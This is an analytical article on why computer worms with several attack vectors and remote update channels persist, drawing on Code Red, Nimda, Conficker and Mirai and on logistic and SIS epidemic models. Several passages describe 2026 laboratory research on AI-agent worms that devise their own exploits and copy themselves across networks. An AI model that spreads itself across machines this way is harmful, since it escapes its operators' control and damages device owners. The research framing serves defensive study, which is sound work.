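# Worms with several attack vectors and remote updates, and how long they lasted

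## Worms, attack vectors and remote updates

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. The first to gain wide notice spread in 1988, and large outbreaks have come in every decade since. A computer virus is usually distinguished from a worm because it attaches itself to a file and needs somebody to open or run it, so it tends to spread more slowly. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) make this distinction in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* but concede that it is not very sharp. Security researchers usually also use "worm" for programs that spread partly on their own and partly through what people do with their email.

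Some worms fade quickly, while others still infect machines years after their release. Two features seem like obvious reasons for a worm to last. It may have several ways of getting onto a machine, so that closing one leaves the others open. Its creators may also be able to send new code to the copies already running. How much either feature has prolonged real outbreaks is a historical question, but it has become newly relevant since June 2026, when a group led from the University of Toronto described a worm that uses a language model to work out its own attacks.

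### How a worm gets onto a machine

To infect a machine, a worm has to find it, copy itself to it, and make the copy run. Worms differ considerably at each step. Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001, and every infected server searched for targets by trying internet addresses at random. The internet had so few machines in 1988 that random guesses would nearly always have missed, so the worm of that year read the addresses of other machines from files on the ones it infected. A few worms wait for other machines to contact them, which is slow but hard to notice.

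The last step, getting the copy to run, affects a worm's speed the most. Code Red attacked a program that was always running and listening for connections, so each new copy started as soon as it arrived. The email worm Melissa ran only when someone opened an attachment. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, put some of its copies on shared disks, where they did not run until somebody logged in or restarted the machine.

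A *vector* is a way for a worm to get onto another machine, such as a software flaw, a guessed password, an email attachment or a USB stick. An *exploit*, one kind of vector, is code that uses a particular software flaw. Code Red had a single vector, an exploit for a flaw in IIS. Mirai, a 2016 worm, took over home routers, video recorders and cameras. It got in by trying default passwords that owners had never changed, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, an analysis by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices.

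A worm's *repertoire* is all the vectors it can use at a given time. Nimda is the standard example of a worm with a large repertoire. *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), which CERT/CC, the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, issued on the day of the outbreak, lists five vectors: email, shared network folders, web pages on infected servers, a flaw in IIS, and the back doors left by two earlier worms. eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*, a trade-press report from the time, lists four.

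The *vulnerable population* is the set of machines that at least one of the worm's vectors can infect. It can be much smaller than the number of machines running the affected software. An estimated 10 million machines ran IIS when Code Red spread, and the worm infected about 360,000 of them, which Weaver and colleagues think may have been essentially every vulnerable server reachable from the public internet.

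### What a patch does

A patch is a correction from the software's maker that removes a flaw. Installing it protects the machine only against exploits for that flaw. A patch for IIS does not stop a user from opening an infected attachment or a worm from guessing a password.

Patching does not remove the worm from a machine that is already infected. In its revised advisory of 25 September 2001, CERT/CC (2001) told owners of infected servers that the only safe course was to format the drive, reinstall everything from trusted media and then apply the patches, preferably while disconnected from any network. A reinstalled server that was still connected could be infected again before it was patched.

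Patches also reach many machines late or never. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, is the best-known case. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, a study from the research institute SRI International, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) report that Microsoft released the patch on 23 October 2008 and that the worm began using the flaw in mid-November. Computers that installed security updates automatically were safe by then, but the worm still infected millions. Porras and colleagues noticed that infections clustered in regions where pirated copies of Windows were common and regular updates rare. They also cite a hospital in Sheffield as a careful institution that may have held back automatic updates to keep its systems stable. Weaver and colleagues had described the same habit five years earlier, writing that many organisations queue patches, test them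 as a group and install them all at once.

Owners of cheap household devices often can't patch them. The software on a router or camera typically ships as one sealed block, as Censys explains, so only the manufacturer can repair a component inside it, and discontinued products never get repairs. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, said in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that the way to patch a home router is to throw it out and buy another.

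### Why a worm with one exploit runs out of machines

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to Code Red's spread. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and *a* the share of them that the worm has infected so far. Let K be the number of further machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the very start, when almost every vulnerable machine it hits is still clean. Later on, a share *a* of those hits lands on machines that already have the worm, so each infected machine gains only K(1 − a) new ones per hour. There are N·a infected machines at work. In a short time dt, then:

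N da = (N a) · K (1 − a) dt

Dividing by N gives the logistic equation, which epidemiologists know well:

da/dt = K a (1 − a), with the solution a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The curve is exponential well before T and flat well after it, because by then nearly every vulnerable machine is infected.

Staniford and colleagues estimated K, the initial compromise rate, at about 1.8 per hour for 19 July 2001, the day Code Red took off. They based this on the rate at which probes arrived at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double every 23 minutes at first, and the worm would take about five hours to go from 1% of the vulnerable machines to 99%. The number of copies stopped rising some hours before midnight UTC because the worm had found most of the servers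 it was going to find, not because defenders had stopped it. At midnight, a timer in its code switched it off.

When the same code became active again on 1 August, repairs had reduced K to about 0.7. K depends on how often a random guess lands on a vulnerable machine. With 360,000 such machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, roughly one guess in 12,000 finds one, and each repaired server lowers that rate. From the ratio of the two K values, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. They describe this as slightly more than half having been fixed in eleven days, although the ratio implies about 60%. Repairs therefore leave a worm fewer machines to infect and make each infected machine take longer to find one.

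The model holds N constant and assumes that an infected machine stays infected. These assumptions are tolerable for one day in July but useless for a year. The model therefore explains why a worm with one exploit stops growing, but not how soon the infected machines get cleaned. Code Red I came back every month for as long as Staniford and colleagues had been watching, and they could not explain why it grew stronger each time.

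A worm that gains a new attack vector has a larger population of vulnerable hosts (N), so an infection curve that had flattened can start to climb again.

### Operators, botnets and update channels

An *operator* is the person or group that controls a worm after its release, and a *botnet* is a set of infected machines that one operator controls. Mirai's original operators were Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman. Jha and White ran a company that sold Minecraft servers protection against floods of junk traffic, and the three used their botnet to produce the floods. In September 2016 the botnet knocked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs offline.

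An *update channel* lets a worm already running on infected machines receive new code or instructions. Weaver and colleagues mention an early example, Hybris, which looked for new modules in internet newsgroups and checked that they were authentic before running them. Conficker had a much more developed version. Every infected machine computed a list of 250 web addresses from the day's date and tried to download a new program from each one in use. Conficker's authors needed to register only one address to reach all the infected machines. Defenders also worked out the lists and registered addresses, but they could not use them to send the machines a program, because Conficker ran only files that carried its authors' digital signature.

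An attack vector lets a worm infect new machines, while an update channel reaches only machines it has already infected. The channel can still prolong an outbreak if the operator uses it to send, for example, a new exploit or a better defence against removal. Staniford and colleagues expected this in 2002 and warned that an updatable worm would stay dangerous even after defenders had removed most traces of it.

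### Three grades of adaptability

Worms differ in who can add to the repertoire, and when.

A worm with a **fixed repertoire** uses only attack vectors that people chose before its release. Nimda had five and never gained another. Defenders can in principle list all of such a worm's vectors and close them one by one, however many there are.

A worm has an **extended repertoire** when people add attack vectors after its release. Conficker A spread only through a Windows flaw, and Conficker B, a rewrite, had two more ways to spread. New vectors can reach running copies through an update channel or come in a new version built from the same code, and someone other than the original author can add them. An attacker made Slapper by putting a new exploit into the source code of an older worm, Scalper. Mirai's code became public around 1 October 2016, and unrelated operators have been building on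 it ever since. One descendant, Aisuru, keeps adding exploits for newly found flaws in device software. Weaver and colleagues observed in 2003 that everything in a scanning worm except the exploit is reusable, so an attacker who has the rest ready can release a worm almost as soon as a flaw is published.

With **self-devised attacks**, the worm itself works out how to get in. This requires an AI agent, a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examines each target, guesses its weaknesses and writes an attack to suit, using a model that runs on the machines it has captured. In fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Every target had at least one exploitable weakness and none ran defensive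 software, so the figure does not predict how far the worm would spread on a well-kept network. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author, pointed out in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that such weaknesses include reused passwords and badly configured databases, for which no patch exists. He also stressed that a human still launches the agent.

Even a worm with a very large library of exploits has a fixed repertoire, because it can only try what is in the library. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* examines the danger that people will use AI to write a powerful exploit and then put it into an ordinary worm. That worm's repertoire still comes from people, however much AI helped them.

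Guan and colleagues do not distinguish worms with a fixed set of exploits from worms whose set was extended after release. They write that every worm so far has targeted a set of vulnerabilities chosen at design time, and that patching these has been enough to interrupt the spread. This holds for any single version of a worm, but it fits poorly with Conficker and Mirai's descendants, where the set kept changing, and those are the cases that might be informative about AI agents.

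No outbreak of a worm that devises its own attacks is on record, so worms with several attack vectors and remote updates are the best available comparison. The AI company Anthropic, which published its own tests in October 2026, said that it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator. Its most successful worm reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, on devices that the researchers had left without passwords. Laboratory runs of a few days cannot show how quickly owners would clean up their machines, or whether a worm would still be around after five years.

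Worms with several attack vectors and remote updates do have a historical record. Like the imagined AI worm, they can keep spreading after the original holes are closed, because their operators can add new exploits, and this seems to be the property that matters most. The resemblance is rough. Human operators add exploits at human speed and use the same ones on every target, while an agent could try something different on each machine within the hour. Operators may also stop updating a worm because they lose interest or go to prison. However, an exploit that a person has tested usually works, whereas the agent that Guan and colleagues built failed in more than half of its attempts. The record could therefore understate or overstate what an AI worm would do, and the main question is whether it is a good enough guide to be useful.

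### Timeline

The dates for 2001 come from Staniford and colleagues, for Conficker from Porras and colleagues, for Mirai and its descendants from Censys, and for 2017 from Guan and colleagues. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) gives the date of the Anthropic tests and quotes an outside computer scientist who cautions that nobody has independently verified them.

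| Date | Worm | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1988 | The first internet worm | Spreads by more than one technique |
| 19 July 2001 | Code Red I | Infects most of its vulnerable population in a day with one exploit |
| 18 September 2001 | Nimda | Starts with five vectors and is still active months later |
| Mid-November 2008 | Conficker A | Starts with one exploit, weeks after the patch |
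| 1 January 2009 | Conficker B | Begins calling for updates; has two added vectors |
| About 1 October 2016 | Mirai | Source code becomes public |
| 2017 | WannaCry, NotPetya | Cause worldwide disruption through a flaw with a months-old patch |
| 2024 | Aisuru | Researchers first identify this descendant of Mirai |
| 19 March 2026 | Aisuru, Kimwolf | US Justice Department announces a takedown of the control servers of both botnets |
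| June 2026 | Toronto laboratory worm | Devises its own attacks on an isolated network |
| 12 October 2026 | Anthropic's test worms | Copy themselves across simulated household devices |

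## What the lifespan of an outbreak means

Code Red I infected almost every server it could reach within a day, stopped when its timer ran out, and then came back each month for as long as Staniford and colleagues monitored it. A day and months are both fair descriptions of how long it lasted. Any claim that extra vectors or remote updates made a worm last longer is ambiguous in the same way. A single outbreak has at least five lifespans, and a *family*, meaning all the worms built from one body of source code, whoever runs them, has a sixth.

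### One invented worm, six lifespans

Suppose a worm exploits a flaw that 100,000 machines have, and infects 90,000 of them in its first week. Most of the other 10,000 are switched off, and the worm infects them as their owners turn them back on, so the number of infected machines peaks in week 10. By then the operator has gone, because police seized his servers in week 4. After the peak, owners clean, repair or scrap machines fast enough to halve the number of infected machines every six months. Somebody else builds a new worm from the same code, and that one is still spreading in year 12.

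| Measure | What it covers | The invented worm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth phase | From release until the steep rise flattens | 1 week |
| Time until the peak | From release until the number of infected machines is highest | 10 weeks |
| Half-life | The time in which that number falls by half after the peak | 6 months |
| Operator control | From release until the operator can no longer reach the machines | 4 weeks |
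| Last observed infection | From release until the last date on which anybody records an infected machine | About 8 years |
| Life of the family | From the first worm's release until the last worm built from its code disappears | More than 12 years |

The police could call this a four-week outbreak, but someone whose computer still has the worm in year five would disagree. With a half-life of six months, 100,000 infected machines take sixteen halvings, or eight years, to fall to one or two. If the peak had been ten times higher, the outbreak would have lasted only about 20 months longer, because a factor of ten is 3.3 halvings. Doubling the half-life would have added eight years. So the length of the outbreak depends heavily on how fast people clean up their machines and rather little on how many machines the worm infected.

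### What each measure is good for

The growth phase and the time until the peak describe how quickly a worm uses up its vulnerable population. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed Conficker in 62 countries and found a similar pattern across them: fast growth, a plateau of varying length, then a gradual decline. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, two years after the worm appeared. Asghari and colleagues thought it unlikely that early peaks reflected successful cleanup, because the countries that peaked early were mostly those where Conficker had grown fastest and so run out of vulnerable machines sooner.

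The half-life is the most useful measure of persistence, provided that the decline is roughly exponential, meaning that the number falls by the same percentage every week. If H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t_P the time of the peak and γ the weekly rate of decline, then the number B at a later time t is:

B(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P)), with a half-life of ln 2 / γ, or about 0.69 / γ

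Conficker's decline fitted this curve well. The median country had a γ of 0.009, which gives a half-life of about a year and a half. But γ reflects weekly cleanups minus new infections and reinfections, so the true cleanup rate can be higher than the decline suggests. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some of their customers caught Conficker again soon after removing it.

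Operator control can end at a different time from all of these. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, tracked two descendants of Mirai, Hajime and Mozi, from July 2022 to February 2023. Nobody had updated Hajime since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in June 2021. Both botnets were nevertheless stable, at about 14,000 and 17,000 machines on an average day. Mozi's net loss of 1.3 machines a day would imply a half-life of some 25 years, but that number is meaningless as a forecast because a half-life is the wrong measure for a stable botnet.

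The same two botnets also show that an outbreak can last much longer than its individual infections. Böck and colleagues recorded a median infection of 5.55 hours in Hajime and 7.32 hours in Mozi. Much of this turnover came from the same devices restarting. A restart removes Hajime, which then has to infect the device again, while Mozi copies itself into the startup folders and returns under a new identifier. A botnet can lose and regain half of its members within hours and still be the same size eight months later.

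The date of the last observed infection is the weakest measure because it depends on someone still looking. The Conficker records that Asghari and colleagues used end in September 2014, when the worm was still active, so they give only a minimum for its lifespan. A single forgotten machine can also push the date later. The lifespan of a worm family is a poor guide to that of any particular outbreak. Mirai's first operators lost their botnet long ago, yet other people still run worms built from their code.

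### Sinkholes, telescopes and antivirus software

Nobody can inspect every computer, so each of these measures rests on indirect counts. The best source for a worm with an update channel is usually a *sinkhole*, a server run by defenders that receives the calls infected machines make to their operator. F-Secure, an antivirus company, registered some of the web addresses on Conficker's daily lists and logged the time and internet address of every connection. Millions of connections arrived daily, and on one day they came from more than 350,000 different addresses. Shin, Gu and colleagues argue in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (2011) that a sinkhole is likely to record most of the infected machines, wherever they are, because every copy has to call in.

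A sinkhole can only start recording once somebody has worked out where the infected machines will call. The Conficker logs begin in February 2009, about three months after the worm appeared. By then the number of infections in countries such as Pakistan and Ukraine was already close to its peak, so Asghari and colleagues had to ignore their growth estimates for those countries. Sinkholes also don't record machines whose firewalls block the outgoing call.

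A *network telescope* is a block of unused internet addresses whose owner records any traffic sent to them. No machine uses the addresses, so an attempt to connect is probably a scan. From the day of Microsoft's patch, CAIDA, an internet measurement group, had been recording scans of the network port that Conficker attacked, and it considered its data among the few to cover the worm's first hours. Between 1,000 and 2,000 addresses per hour were already scanning the port, and an analyst has to separate these from the worm. Shin and colleagues note that a telescope covers only a small part of the internet. It also misses worms that spread only by email.

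Antivirus companies can count detections on their customers' machines, and ESET still ranked Conficker sixth among the world's botnets in June 2014. However, a detection can mean that the software blocked an infection, and the count omits machines without antivirus software. This is a serious gap for Conficker, which switched off popular antivirus products.

Different methods produced very different counts of the same worm. In April 2009 the Conficker Working Group, the defenders' joint organisation, counted just under 4.6 million addresses, including 1.2 million for variant C, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*. Antivirus firms put variant C alone at 3.5 million machines, according to iTnews' *Conficker botnet estimated at 3.5 million computers*. The antivirus company Kaspersky monitored direct connections between infected machines for 24 hours and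 found 200,652 addresses, but one of its researchers told eWEEK, for *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*, that the total was still in the millions. The *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, also notes that estimates varied widely. Comparing one worm's sinkhole count with another's antivirus count would therefore be close to useless.

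### Why an address is not a machine

Sinkholes and telescopes record IP addresses, and internet providers often give a customer a new one, so a single infected computer can appear in the logs as several. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, whereas a Dutch subscriber could keep the same one for months. Asghari and colleagues plotted the number of Conficker addresses in both countries over periods from three hours to a week in February 2011. The German total rose far more steeply as the period grew, although the daily number was stable, so most of the extra addresses probably came from computers that had already been counted.

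Over long periods, the number of addresses recorded far exceeds the number of infected machines. The Conficker sinkhole recorded about 178 million different addresses a year, while Asghari and colleagues estimated that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Hajime used 881,616 addresses in eight months but only about 18,000 on an average day. Shin and colleagues counted 24.9 million Conficker addresses in eight days of January 2010 and called them victims, assuming that the numbers of addresses and machines differed only slightly. Asghari and colleagues object that the two numbers can differ by a factor of ten in some countries.

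Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount, because a home router, a company network or some internet providers may put many computers behind one public address. According to Computerwoche, the Working Group conceded that it might be over-counting home users and under-counting companies. Without some identifier in the worm itself, there is no good way to count the machines behind a shared address.

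Böck, Levin and colleagues measured the first error in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, using devices whose true number they knew. The devices were small probes that volunteers around the world host to measure the internet. Each probe has a permanent identifier and regularly reports its current address. Counting different addresses overstated the number of probes by 14% over one day, by a factor of 2.06 over a week and by a factor of 5.12 over 28 days. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch cleanup scheme, uses daily averages on the grounds that changing addresses distort counts only beyond 24 hours. The 14% suggests that even one day is slightly too long.

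Asghari and colleagues used an even shorter period. They counted the different addresses in each country in each hour and took the average. This misses every computer that is off, so it understates the total. But if the hourly count is always, say, a third of the true number, both fall by the same percentage each week, and the estimated half-life is correct.

The method fails when the fraction changes. China's count fell sharply near the end of 2010, and Asghari and colleagues found signs that the cause was a move to a newer type of address that the sinkholes couldn't record, rather than a cleanup. They left out India because its providers commonly put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia because its counts dropped and fluctuated for months, probably because of national filtering. The sinkholes also broke down, usually for hours and once for several weeks. To remove these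 gaps, the researchers compared each weekly figure with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. These corrections are sensible, and the resulting rates of decline are much more trustworthy than any published total.

### How long viruses lasted in the 1990s

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, provide a baseline from before Code Red and Nimda for judging a worm's lifespan. They used infection records published in the magazine Virus Bulletin between February 1996 and March 2000 to work out how long 814 viruses stayed in circulation. They calculated the share still alive at a given age separately for file viruses (which infect programs), boot viruses (which infect the part of a disk that starts the computer) and macro viruses (which infect documents).

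Many viruses disappeared within two months. After that, the share of survivors fell exponentially, in proportion to e^(−t/τ), where t is the virus's age and τ its characteristic lifetime. The estimated τ was about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and six to nine months for file viruses. This means that half of the remaining boot and macro viruses disappeared about every ten months, and half of the remaining file viruses every four to six months. These half-lives are for viruses dying out, whereas Conficker's year and a half is for machines, so the two aren't directly comparable.

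Antivirus software that could deal with a new virus usually appeared within days or weeks of the first report. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that persistence depended more on whether people adopted protective measures than on how soon a remedy existed. The surviving viruses were also rare. Their *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that a typical one infects about one computer in 1,000 or fewer. Standard epidemic models don't easily explain viruses that are both persistent and rare, because they predict that an infection either dies out quickly or reaches a large share of the population, unless its spreading rate is almost exactly at the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's explanation is that a few computers exchange data with far more partners than average, and these hubs can sustain even a slowly spreading virus at a low level. That seems plausible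 for email and shared files, but it fits less well with worms like Code Red that pick addresses at random.

The baseline probably underrepresents long-lived viruses, because it includes only those that both appeared and died within the 50 months and leaves out any still circulating in March 2000. A virus counted as dead once it dropped out of the records, which could happen while a few infected machines remained. Most of these viruses needed a person to pass on a disk or a file, so they are an imperfect comparison for worms that spread by themselves.

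Even so, a famous worm's long survival may be partly luck. Conficker was 67 months old when ESET ranked it sixth. If the 14-month curve held that far, which the data cannot confirm, a little under 1% of the viruses on it would live as long. Out of several hundred, a few might do so without extra vectors or remote updates, and people tend to study the survivors. Luck is a less likely explanation for Conficker still having close to a million infected machines at that age. The number of infected machines at a given age, and how fast it is falling, are therefore better evidence of what a worm's features contributed than survival alone.

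## How a second vector can prolong an outbreak

A second vector can help a worm in three ways. It can speed up the spread among machines the worm would have infected anyway, reach machines that the original vector cannot, and reinfect machines that their owners have cleaned. These effects change different measures of an outbreak's lifespan. If the set of vulnerable machines is fixed, only reinfection can keep an outbreak going indefinitely.

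### Faster spread and wider access

CommWarrior, a phone virus released in 2005, could copy itself to nearby phones over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and send itself as a multimedia message (MMS) to the numbers in the phone's address book. In *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, Wang, González and colleagues (2009) simulated viruses of this kind using a mobile provider's anonymised billing records, which showed whom each customer called and which phone mast was closest at the time.

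In the simulations, an MMS virus finished spreading within hours, but it could only reach phones linked to its starting point by an unbroken chain of contacts with the same operating system. If that system ran on fewer than about 9.5% of all phones, the chains broke up into small clusters and a large outbreak was impossible. A Bluetooth virus eventually reached every susceptible phone because people move around, but this took several months when the operating system's share was 1%. A virus with both vectors did better than a virus with only one. At a 15% share, it spread quickly through the largest cluster by MMS and then reached the others by Bluetooth. It spread about three times as fast as an MMS virus when the share was above 9.5%, and almost like a Bluetooth virus when the share was 1%.

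If a second vector only speeds up a worm's spread, it shortens the growth phase and brings the peak forward, so the outbreak is more sudden but not longer. If it lets the worm reach more devices, it raises the peak and can delay it, as when a worm keeps spreading to new clusters of phones over Bluetooth after infecting all the phones it can reach by MMS. But a higher peak alone adds little to the time until the last infection.

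A second vector prolongs an outbreak more if the machines it reaches are poorly maintained. If infections have a half-life of 7 weeks on nine-tenths of the infected machines and 28 weeks on the other tenth, which nobody maintains, the neglected machines make up more than four-fifths of the remaining infections after a year. The outbreak then declines almost as slowly as the infections on those machines. A vector into a small, neglected group can therefore prolong an outbreak more than one into a large, well-maintained group.

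### Reinfection and the SIS model

Wang and colleagues' simulated phones stayed infected forever, so studying reinfection requires a different model. A machine can catch a worm again if it has a weak password, which patches don't fix. Märtens, Asghari and colleagues give two more reasons in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution*. Companies routinely restore computers from saved copies of the system, which can bring back an old flaw, and a worm can survive unnoticed on a USB stick until somebody plugs it into a cleaned machine.

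The standard model for this is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which a cleaned machine immediately becomes vulnerable again. According to *Internet malware propagation* (2026), Kephart and White were the first to propose it for malware, in 1991. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) associates it with places where patching is incomplete or users keep disabling their protection. The main alternative, the susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model, treats cleaned machines as permanently immune. The SIS equation is:

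dy/dt = βy(1 − y) − δy

Here y is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected at time t, and dy/dt is the rate at which y changes. The first term is the Code Red equation with K replaced by the infection rate β, the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per week if all the others were clean. The new second term subtracts δy, where the cleanup rate δ is the share of infected machines that owners clean per week.

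When very few machines are infected, 1 − y is almost 1, so the equation simplifies to:

dy/dt ≈ (β − δ)y

The infection grows if β is larger than δ and shrinks if it is smaller, so the threshold is β/δ = 1. An average infection lasts 1/δ weeks, which means that β/δ is the number of machines that one infected machine passes the worm to before its owner cleans it. Above the threshold, the infected share rises until new infections and cleanups balance. Setting dy/dt to zero gives this steady state:

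y = 1 − δ/β

Below the threshold, a small infection declines exponentially at the rate δ − β, so its half-life is about 0.69 / (δ − β). This rate corresponds to the γ that Asghari and colleagues measured for Conficker.

Many real viruses seem to have spread too slowly to sustain themselves. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a statistical analysis of incidents in a large group of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold.

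### Two vectors that are too weak on their own

Suppose a hypothetical worm can spread by exploiting a software flaw and by guessing passwords. Owners clean 10% of the infected machines per week, so δ = 0.10. At the start, each infected machine would infect 0.08 others per week through the exploit and 0.05 through password guessing. Neither rate reaches 0.10, so a worm with only one of these vectors would die out. Together they give β = 0.13, which is above the threshold of 0.10, and the infected share of machines settles at 1 − 0.10/0.13, or about 23%.

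If there are 100,000 vulnerable machines, the number infected settles at about 23,000. Every week owners clean about 2,300 of them, and the worm infects 2,300 others. The average infection lasts ten weeks, but the outbreak continues indefinitely. Starting from 1% of the machines, the worm would take about two years to reach half of its steady state, because β is only slightly larger than δ.

Now suppose a patch closes the flaw on every machine at once. Only password guessing remains, so β falls to 0.05 and the infection starts to decline. A small remaining infection halves about every 14 weeks, compared with 7 weeks if there were no reinfection. The first halving from 23% takes only about 12 weeks, because more of the guesses hit machines that are already infected. Password guessing could never have started an outbreak by itself, but with it the infection would take nearly four years to fall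 from 23,000 machines to one, instead of two years.

An update that adds a new exploit raises the infection rate β, and one that makes the worm harder to remove lowers the cleanup rate δ. The steady state depends only on the ratio β/δ, so halving δ has the same effect on it as doubling β.

| Situation | β | δ | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 0.08 | 0.10 | Dies out, halving about every 35 weeks |
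| Password guessing only, or both vectors after the patch | 0.05 | 0.10 | Dies out, halving about every 14 weeks |
| Both vectors, no patch | 0.13 | 0.10 | Settles at about 23% |
| After the patch, an update adds a vector with a rate of 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | Settles at about 9% |
| After the patch, an update makes the worm harder to remove | 0.05 | 0.04 | Settles at 20% |

The shape of a decline is not enough to tell whether reinfection or slow cleaning prolonged it. A half-life of 14 weeks fits a worm whose infected machines reinfect others at a rate of 0.05 per week while owners clean 10% of infected machines per week. It fits equally well if the worm infects no other machines and owners clean only 5% per week. Märtens and colleagues, who fitted a version of the SIS model to six years of Conficker data, warn that different combinations of parameters often produce similar curves, which makes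 it nearly impossible to draw confident conclusions about security from them. So a long half-life alone is poor evidence that extra vectors prolonged an outbreak, and evidence of actual reinfections is much better.

### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that both vectors reach the same machines. If they don't, a single y can't describe the outbreak, and the result depends on what a machine needs to pass the worm on.

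Some worms can use every vector from any infected machine. A worm that got in by guessing a password can still attack a software flaw on other computers, even if its current host never had that flaw. At the start, each infected machine then infects 0.08 + 0.05 others per week, as before, and the outbreak sustains itself even if no machine has both weaknesses. The second vector also lets the worm reach more machines.

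Other vectors work only if the infected machine has the relevant connection. A virus can't leave by Bluetooth from a phone without Bluetooth. If no machine had both connections, the two infections in the example would never meet, and both would die out. *Epidemics in partially overlapped multiplex networks* (2013) analyses networks that share some of their machines. As the shared fraction approaches zero, the threshold becomes that of the network where the infection spreads more easily, so adding a second weak vector barely helps. The review *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014) reports that the threshold is lowest when nearly every machine belongs to both networks. In that situation, Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *Multiple routes transmitted epidemics on multiplex networks* (2013) that an epidemic can spread even if each route is well below its own threshold.

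The example also adds the two rates, which is right only if the vectors do not compete. A scanning worm may have a limited number of probes to divide between them. If it split them evenly, β would be 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065, lower than if it used only the exploit, and no other split would reach 0.10 either. In *Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2015) note that splitting a fixed effort between two routes always does less than putting it all into the better one, when at least one route can cause an outbreak alone. Addition is more plausible for a worm that scans the network while its emails wait in people's inboxes.

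β and δ are constant in the example, and the number of vulnerable machines never changes. In reality, owners eventually replace old machines with ones that have neither weakness, which can end an outbreak that the model treats as permanent. The steady state is also not strictly permanent in the mathematics. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, show that an infection in any finite network must eventually disappear by chance, although in a large, densely connected network above the threshold this takes so long that it never happens in practice.

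The model also assumes that every infected machine is equally likely to reach every other. Van Mieghem and colleagues found that the threshold for an arbitrary network depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are connected, and a larger eigenvalue means a lower threshold. This eigenvalue is never smaller than the average number of connections per machine. The hubs that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani described can raise it well above that average, so a worm on a network with such hubs might persist without its second vector.

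### Conficker's three ways of choosing targets

*Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2015) argues that Conficker was a real case of weak ways of spreading that succeeded only when combined. An infected machine probed random addresses across the internet (global probing), addresses in its own block of 256 (local probing), and addresses in ten neighbouring blocks (neighbourhood probing).

The study used the CAIDA network telescope's records for 21 November 2008, when the worm broke out, and excluded addresses that had already been sending the telescope traffic on two earlier days. An address counted as infected from its first probe and as recovered after its last probe of the day. The study attributed a new infection to local probing if the address's block already had an infection, to neighbourhood probing if the nearest infection was in one of the ten neighbouring blocks, and to global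 probing otherwise. By this rule, about 61% of new infections came from local probing, 23% from neighbourhood probing and 16% from global probing, although the worm sent 89% of its probes to random addresses. The rule probably overstates local infections somewhat, since a random probe can also land in a block that is already infected.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the fitted rates to a simulated network of 100,000 blocks with five vulnerable machines each. Global probing alone failed because it found too few victims, and local probing alone could not leave the blocks where it started. A mix of 80% global and 20% local probing caused a large, rapid outbreak because global probes found new blocks and local probes then infected most of the vulnerable machines in them. They conclude that Conficker would have vanished without significant impact if it had used only one probing mode.

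Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the worm could not have spread without mixing global and neighbourhood probing is too strong, though their evidence that mixing made it faster is much more convincing. In their simulation, neighbourhood probing alone produced a large but very slow outbreak. The case against global probing also depends on how long a machine keeps scanning. An infected machine sent about 82 probes every ten minutes to roughly 1.07 billion possible addresses, of which 430,135 showed up as infected that day. If all its probes were random, it would infect about 0.03 machines every ten minutes, or about 0.5 in the 156 minutes before the average machine "recovered". That is below the one new infection per machine needed to keep the worm spreading. But a computer that was switched off for the night also counted as recovered, even if it resumed scanning the next morning. With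 a total of just over five hours of scanning per machine, global probing alone would have passed the threshold. The later count of millions of infections also suggests that there were far more vulnerable machines than the ones seen on the first day.

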